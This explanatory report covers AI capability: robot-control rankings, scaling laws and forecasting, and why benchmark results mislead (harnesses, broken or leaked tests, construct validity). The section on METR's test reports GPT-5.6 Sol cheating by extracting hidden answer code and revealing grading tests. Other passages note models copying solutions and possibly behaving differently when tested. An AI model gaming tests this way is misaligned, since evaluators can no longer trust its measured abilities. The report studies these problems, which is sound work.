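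Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, suspects otherwise about the newest models. Its Robot Intelligence Index compares systems by how often one outscores another on the same benchmark, in much the same way as chess ratings do:

$$\text{odds of outscoring a rival} = 10^{(\text{difference in rating})/400}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. On 23 November 2026, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. GPT-6.2 Astra led π0 by about 800 points.

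A system can have 100 to 1 odds of beating a poor rival and still perform poorly itself. On the hardest tasks in a benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model finished about one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115. Playground also offers to evaluate developers' models, so it has a commercial interest in making robot rankings seem important.

Its analysis of the cause is more useful. Language models control robots largely by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better. This was mostly true across 21 models, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding and robot control. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot control rating was 382 points higher than its coding results predicted, which multiplies its odds of beating any rival by about nine. A rise in general ability didn't explain the gap either. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much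 better than Gemini 4 Argon at coding but only slightly better at controlling robots.

Playground believes that some laboratories are now training their models specifically to control robots, though it concedes that public results can't identify the cause. Only the developers know what was in the training data, but the explanation is plausible because OpenAI again has staff working on robotics, one of whom made the painting video. Better spatial reasoning would also help a model more with robots than with ordinary programming, and OpenAI had advertised the first Astra's ability to make three-dimensional models of houses and car transmissions.

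Even without secret robot data, the models learned from records of people's physical experience, and some kinds of record seem to preserve much more of that experience than others. In a press release, LiberAI (2026), which makes a glove that records hand movements, says that robot models trained on 10,000 hours of its recordings did better than models trained on two million hours of web video, after both had the same further training on robots. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the result makes sense, because a video of someone tightening a screw doesn't show a robot how to move its own fingers.

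### What the results mean for the four claims

These results weaken the *acquisition claim*, that general intelligence can develop only through a body. GPT-6.2 Astra can find a route across an unfamiliar room and work an abacus with a humanoid's hands after five practice episodes. It presumably acquired nearly all of the general ability this requires before any contact with that robot. If its training included undisclosed robot data, the example would be weaker evidence but would still count. The policies on *RoboDojo* certainly learned from robot data, yet they were worse than the first Astra at tasks that required more thought, so robot data can't fully explain Astra's success. A defender of the claim can still say that human bodies supplied the experience, but that would mean the machine itself doesn't need a body.

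A narrower version of the claim is more plausible, that the feel for gripping, pressing and letting go can develop only through physical practice. This would explain the models' trouble with dishes and laundry, since people find this knowledge the hardest to put into words. But policies that learned from robots' movements have the same trouble. None of the ten on *RoboDojo*'s physical robots ever plugged in the charger. Skilled handling may be very difficult to learn by any present method, which was Moravec's point.

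LeCun's position also needs qualifying, because a model that puts a block in a bowl 95% of the time contains some knowledge of the physical world, whatever its source. He could fairly reply that these systems learned from images, and perhaps much other data, as well as text, and that none of them moves nearly as well as a cat.

The results give almost no evidence for or against the *understanding claim*. Someone who thinks a text-only system merely arranges words can say that this one merely arranges words and commands. Those who think the body is part of the mind can point out that the model had a body, at least a simulated one, during the test. Both could keep their views even if every model had loaded the washing machine perfectly.

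The *scope claim* is about the meaning of "general", so no score can settle it. But the score of zero for physical skill, which was only assumed for GPT-5, now looks too low for the newest models, since they can do quite a lot with a robot they were not trained to control.

According to the *evidence claim*, only physical performance would be convincing proof of intelligence. Language models can now start to provide this evidence, but it is harder to interpret than Harnad assumed. He imagined a single robot whose abilities were all its own. In AA-Robotics-Sim, one program chooses the actions and another keeps the robot on its feet. In Robocurve's test, the same model stood the bottles up five times out of ten or ten out of ten, depending on software outside the model.

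## Can capability be predicted before a model is trained?

Before developers train a language model, they can predict quite accurately how well it will predict text. It is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do with that skill, such as plan a tap repair, and harder still to predict how well a robot will carry out the repair. Good predictions would save money, because training a large model is expensive. They could also give people warning of a dangerous ability before it exists.

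### The formula for loss

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

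A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of smaller models, that relates a model's error to its size, training data or computation. The version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) is:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the model's size, in parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue.
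- A and B determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size and from its limited data.
- a and b determine how quickly those two amounts shrink as N and D grow.

Researchers train many small models, record their losses, and find the values of E, A, B, a and b that fit best. They can then put in N and D for a model that hasn't been trained yet and predict its loss.

Suppose E is 1.7, each of the two fractions is 0.2, and a and b are both 0.3. The loss is then 2.1. Making the model ten times larger roughly halves the first fraction, because 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2, and the loss falls to 2.0. Using ten times as much data as well lowers the loss to 1.9. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this improvement of 0.2 requires a hundred times as much computation. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.1.

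The formula also helps developers decide how to divide their computation between a larger model and more data. The 2022 paper projected that the computation used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, would have produced a better model if used to train one with 40 billion parameters on more data. Researchers still use the formula. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it after choosing the best training settings for each combination of N and D, since a badly tuned small model would distort the curve.

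### Why a smooth fall in loss can hide a jump in success

Suppose someone asks a model for the part number of a tap cartridge. The answer is ten tokens long, and one wrong token means the wrong part. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole number right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Success on the whole answer |
|---|---|
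| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per token rises by 30 percentage points, but success rises by only 11. When accuracy rises five points, from 0.90 to 0.95, success rises by 25. The model improves steadily, but someone who looked only at whole answers might think it had suddenly acquired an ability. Researchers call such apparent jumps *emergence*. For the same reason, a robot that gets 96% of its steps right can fail at most long jobs.

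Real errors aren't independent, because one wrong token can lead to others, and a model that has memorised the number may get all ten right. But the example shows why testing small models can tell researchers so little about larger ones. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test, and if all the small models score zero, researchers have no trend to extend.

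Giving credit for each correct token would solve the problem in this example. Multiple-choice tests don't require long answers, but they have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced through five families of models and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right choice a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives "cartridge", the right answer, a probability of 2% and "aerator" 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the choices. It gets the question right. A larger model gives "cartridge" 4% and "aerator" 6%. It has doubled the probability of the right answer, as a scaling law might have predicted, but it gets the question wrong.

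To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, researchers have to predict the probabilities it will give to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used only the log-probability of the right answer. When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the other choices, this fell to 40% of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. They think it may be possible to find scaling laws for wrong answers as well.

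### How often predictions of test scores succeed

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional way to predict a benchmark score. Researchers first predict the model's loss from the computation planned for training, and then use an S-shaped curve to convert the loss into a score, a step that causes most of the difficulty.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, as models got better at predicting text, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. Small changes to the experiment could also alter the trend. Results on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in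 other ways.

Loss predicts capability better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, design and training settings, as long as the researchers kept the data fixed. This is a serious restriction, because developers often change the data to improve the next model.

An Apple team is more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict the score directly from computation:

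$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the proportion of correct answers, adjusted for guessing where necessary, and C is the training computation. Researchers fit A and α separately for each benchmark. The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematics problems.

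These results don't really contradict those of Lourie and colleagues, who reanalysed other people's experiments, whereas the Apple team controlled the data and the training method. The Apple team also left out models that scored less than five points above guessing, so its formula is useful only once an ability has begun to show. People who worry about dangerous abilities would like a warning before then. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI made a bolder prediction for GPT-4, using models trained with about a thousandth of the computation to predict its average performance on programming problems. OpenAI noted, however, that results on individual problems could get worse as models grew.

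### Giving small models a hint

Making a test easier is one way to get information from models that score zero on it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the model part of a worked solution. A small model might need to see 80% of the solution before it can finish the problem, while a larger one needs only 40%, which shows progress even if neither can solve the problem unaided. The researchers fit a single S-shaped surface relating scores to model size and the amount of help, then used it to predict the score of a larger model with no help.

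One test of this method used Delphi, a set of models trained for research on scaling. In this test the help took a different form, with a stronger model that could see the solution influencing each token. Models trained with at most 10^20 operations were used to predict the mathematics score of one trained with a thousand times as many. The prediction was within three points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across five families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the ordinary forecast, based on two small models, was that a large one would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by three points.

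The large models already existed, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check their predictions immediately but were not forecasting the future. Their method also needs correct worked solutions, so it can't be used on unsolved problems. It works much better with several training runs at each size, because chance affects how a small model turns out. With one run at each size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

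*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gets even lower errors by using a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from how it has changed so far. The average error on 66 tasks is 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. This could help a developer decide whether to continue a training run, but it can't predict accuracy before the run has started.

### Predicting one test from another

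Few researchers can afford to train dozens of models to fit a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. Like Krakauer, who looked for a general factor in language models, they found that models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Three combinations of scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. They interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

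Within a family, they found that each ability follows a simple rule:

$$S = \theta \log C + \nu$$

Model families differ in their starting level of ability and in how efficiently they turn training computation into ability, but the relationship between ability and performance on harder tasks seems to be much the same for all of them. Ruan and colleagues fitted that relationship to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many steps. Programming ability was the best predictor of performance as an agent.

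This prediction is impressive, but it relied on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, so it could only be made after GPT-4 was trained. To use the method before training, a developer would have to predict those simpler scores from computation, and would need θ and ν for a model family that might not have any members yet. Developers also train models further after the main stage of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can raise scores substantially without changing the computation used in the main stage, so it estimates the best performance that models can reach with a given amount of computation, instead of the average.

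In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. They drew up 18 scales covering areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on that scale, even if its other abilities exceed the question's other demands.

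They tested 15 models and trained a simple program to predict from these ratings which questions each model would get right. They judged the program by its AUROC. If we pick at random one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a better chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
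|---|---|---|
| From tasks the program had seen | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From unseen tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. The program did nearly as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones, which matters to a buyer with an unusual job. On unseen benchmarks, its predictions got worse mainly for models trained to reason at length, which include many newer models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models including GPT-4o. That figure may be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 in the 2025 version. If so, it isn't a percentage of correct predictions, and it doesn't apply to new tasks.

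The ability scores come from testing a finished model, so they can't be measured in advance. A developer could try to predict them from the scores of smaller models, but this would add another source of error. None of the 18 scales measures physical skill. One covers reasoning about space and physical objects, but the benchmarks tested this over only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft says researchers could extend the method to embodied systems, which would require ratings for demands such as grip and balance.

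### Computation as a legal proxy

Regulators have to decide which models need special attention before there is a reliable curve for predicting capability, so the European Union's AI Act uses training computation instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. By the rule of 6 × N × D, a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

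Computation is attractive mainly because developers know the amount early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computation beforehand. Developers have to notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. The notice can therefore be due before there is a model to benchmark.

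Lawmakers knew the proxy was crude. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve and be supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

OpenAI's models show that training computation can be a crude guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, although it came later and is generally considered more capable. Epoch AI says this is because OpenAI concentrated on the training that comes after the main stage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations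 to continue the pattern. A forecast of GPT-5's capability based on that pattern would have been wrong about the computation, and even a forecaster who knew the correct figure might have expected a weaker model than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI counted only the final training run. If we include experiments, GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5. So the link between computation and capability may be stronger than it looks, but a developer can move computation to stages that a simple threshold doesn't cover.

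Smaller models can also learn from larger ones. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, answered 68.3%. The smaller model benefited from the computation used to train R1, which its parameter count doesn't reflect.

These examples count against using computation to rank models. They are a weaker objection to the Act, which only has to pick out models for closer examination. A threshold can still be useful for that even if computation ranks the models above it in the wrong order. It fails when a dangerous model stays below it, and the Commission's power to classify such models helps only if somebody notices them.

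### Extending a trend

Forecasters can also ignore how models work and extend the line of past results. The best-known example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the leading model's horizon after *t* days is:

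$$H = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

H₀ is the starting horizon and *d* is the doubling time in days. The doubling time was 89 days in METR's results since 2024 and about 196 days in the full series since 2019.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 92 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours |

Both forecasts start from the same model and use the same organisation's data, but the longer is nearly five times the shorter, and after two years it would be about 22 times as long. The formula doesn't determine which period to use. The recent trend may reflect a lasting change in how developers train models, or a burst of progress that will fade. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so results on them could not show which forecast was better.

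The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. One possible reason, suggested by the ten-token example, is that a benchmark on which every model scores near zero looks far from solved even if scores are about to rise steeply.

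Better benchmark results than expected don't necessarily mean that experts' dates for AGI are too late. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Models could do much better than expected on benchmarks and still be a long way from that. The definition also leaves out physical jobs such as plumbing, so the survey is little help in predicting when machines will be able to do them.

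### Why robots have no general curve

Researchers have found scaling laws for robots, but only narrow ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) studied policies that learn a single task by copying demonstrations. The researchers varied the number of places and objects in the training data, then tested each policy in new places or with new objects. Performance on these tests improved approximately as a power law, the same kind of relationship as in the formula for loss. For example, if policies trained in 8 kitchens failed 40% of the time in new kitchens, and policies trained in 16 failed 30% of the time, a power law would predict a failure rate of 22.5% for 32 kitchens.

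The study also looked separately at the effect of adding demonstrations while keeping the places and objects the same. The distinction matters because a hundred recordings of one tap may teach a robot less than one recording each of a hundred taps. A developer who wants to sell a tap-mending robot could use such a curve to decide how many kitchens to visit, but it wouldn't predict whether the robot could also hang up a shirt.

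A general curve would need a common unit of experience. Language researchers can count tokens, and although some text is more useful than other text, a token is the same unit in every experiment. An hour of robot data could be folding towels, driving around an empty room or video from a person's camera glasses. Robot bodies also vary, even within one model. In the pipe-insertion study, a policy that usually worked on one arm nearly always failed on another of the same model, so data from one machine may be much less useful on the next.

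Robotics also lacks an easily computed measure comparable to loss in language modelling. Researchers can calculate how closely a policy's movements match a demonstration, but a two-millimetre error may be harmless when wiping a table and cause failure when inserting a charger. The policy's own mistakes also lead it into positions that the demonstrations never covered. Researchers usually have to run the robot to find out whether a policy works, and as Arkhangelskiy found, detecting small differences reliably takes hundreds of trials. Plotting a ten-point curve for hundreds of tasks would therefore be extremely expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but the resulting curve predicts performance in the simulator rather than on a real robot.

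Forecasters can't simply use trends in language performance to predict how well a language model will control a robot, since coding results didn't predict GPT-6.2 Astra's skill with robots. Extrapolating from past robot results is no safer. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but in the next three months the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival on those tasks rose 21-fold. Playground's forecasts for a year ahead depend just as heavily on the period chosen. The top system would finish about a quarter of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark at the pace of the past two years, but about nine in ten at the pace since September.

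## Why do tests of a finished model leave its cognitive capability uncertain?

Developers can test a finished model by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. This ought to be much more reliable than predicting its abilities by extending a curve, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and in real use. It found that tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. The report is the nearest thing to an official assessment, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its evidence ends in December 2025, and several cases from 2026 show that tests can also make a model look much weaker than it is.

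### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both results on the same day.

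The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets long. The two headline scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting, but the table shows that this doesn't explain the difference between the scores.

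| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning usually helped with the standard harness, although Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, and Astra's worst score with the adapter was 34 points higher than its best without it.

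The standard harness allows fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what the model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. Because both setups are useful, neither score is the "real" one. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The same problem arose in Robocurve's bottle test, where Astra's success depended on the control software.

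Comparing scores across harnesses is a common mistake, however. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

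### Whether cheating counts

Even with a single harness, the result can depend on how the tester marks the answers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work.

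METR could count these attempts in three ways, with very different results.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits a buyer, who wants the job done as asked, but it may underestimate the model, which could perhaps have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming ability when it showed skill at exploiting the tests. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. This makes the interval very wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time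 work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test provided little evidence for it.

### Too few long tasks

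METR's estimate would have been uncertain even if the model had never cheated. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks around that length, including some the model fails. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. One lucky success among those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Because it had so few long tasks, METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

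Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive because someone has to measure how long each task takes a skilled person. A 40-hour task takes a week of that person's time. By the time the new tasks are ready, models may have improved so much that testing them requires even longer ones.

Astra now scores near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 too, at least when it uses the Provider Adapter. This may be partly why reasoning seemed to make no difference there. A model twice as good at learning new games could not score much higher.

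### Faulty and leaked questions

A test's answer key can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test that OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of each problem and changes the code, then hidden tests check the result. By early 2026, the best score was rising more slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the questions.

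OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail.

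OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

However, the models did have some prior knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions, which shows that they had seen this material in training. The audit doesn't show how many points each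 model gained from this, so nobody can subtract the effect from its score.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but in July it withdrew that advice too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

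These faults can lower or raise a model's score, because some tests reject correct solutions while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that top score must come from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

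OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming the test when its models fail. But its audits are more credible because they also found faults that inflate scores, including those of its own models.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Even a test with no faulty questions, no leaks and no ceiling may measure something other than what its name suggests. This is the problem of construct validity.

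In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts that people disagree about or that have no clear definition. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

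One of their examples concerns the many benchmarks that borrow questions from human exams. When an exam forbids calculators, its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on such an exam may do badly with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. The exam is a good test for people, but its score doesn't tell us how well a model can do the mathematics that an engineer needs.

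In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, their rankings should agree more closely with one another than with the rankings from knowledge tests. But the rankings often agreed about as closely between the two groups of tests as within each group.

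This could mean that the tests fail to separate two abilities, or that the abilities rise together in current models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for a general ability that improves performance on everything, like the common factor Krakauer found. Either way, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

How a test was scored also affected how it ranked models, sometimes more than its subject did. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests in the study, those that used another language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they were supposed to measure different things. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and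 John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just be bad at noticing that the information is missing.

A model can also score well on tests that leave out things that matter in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

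### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model solves a problem without cheating, and the answer wasn't in its training data, it can solve that problem. A failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the cause may be a badly worded instruction, a missing tool or too little time.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol's first results on ARC-AGI-3 is a good example. The model's official score of 7.8% surprised the company, because the same model had done well at several commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what its staff found when they examined the attempts:

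1. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
2. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. The model then lost track of what it had done as well as what it had thought.

OpenAI changed both settings to match those in its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The model had not changed, so the first score was not proof that it couldn't learn unfamiliar games.

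This account comes from OpenAI, which prefers the higher number, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra, with and without similar features, support the main point. A test score is better understood as a minimum for what the model could achieve with more help, because somebody may find a better harness that raises even the 38.3% score.

Luck makes failures weaker evidence too. A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time will fail 100 attempts in a row about one time in 20. A tester who saw this might conclude that the model can't do the task. But a user who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough for a task such as breaking into a computer system.

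For this reason, Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That seems the right response to this kind of evidence, though some of those models may not have needed the safeguards because they could not have given much help.

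A success also leaves uncertainty, because it shows that a model can do a task but not that it can do it reliably. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The 50% figure matters more to someone worried about misuse, and the 80% figure to someone who wants to delegate a job without supervising it.

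Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### What better testing can repair

Keeping the questions secret is the best protection against leaks, and Burnell and colleagues recommend it for their proposed tests of AGI. But secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find, because fewer people can check them. Even with secret questions, testers have to choose how to run the test. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% both came from games that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

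Testing people on the same tasks helps to show what a model's score means, but only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human comparison. The choice of comparison also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC Prize's public games, which looks weak beside ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of its games but respectable beside OpenAI's estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones. Both human figures can be true, because a game that people can solve may still be hard for an ordinary player.

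Comparing a model with people also requires testing both under the same conditions. ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play the games without tools. In a further experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs during the games, and it built maze solvers and other tools. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, not as a like-for-like comparison with people.

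Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to choose the most flattering result. METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and described the cheating in detail. But evaluators depend on developers for access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Outside evaluators also face a shortage of 16-hour tasks, which independence doesn't fix.

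Testing a model with several harnesses shows how much the result depends on the software, and ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both of its own harnesses. But such tests still leave out every harness that nobody has tried, and they are expensive. Astra's twelve results in the table cost nearly $360,000 in total.

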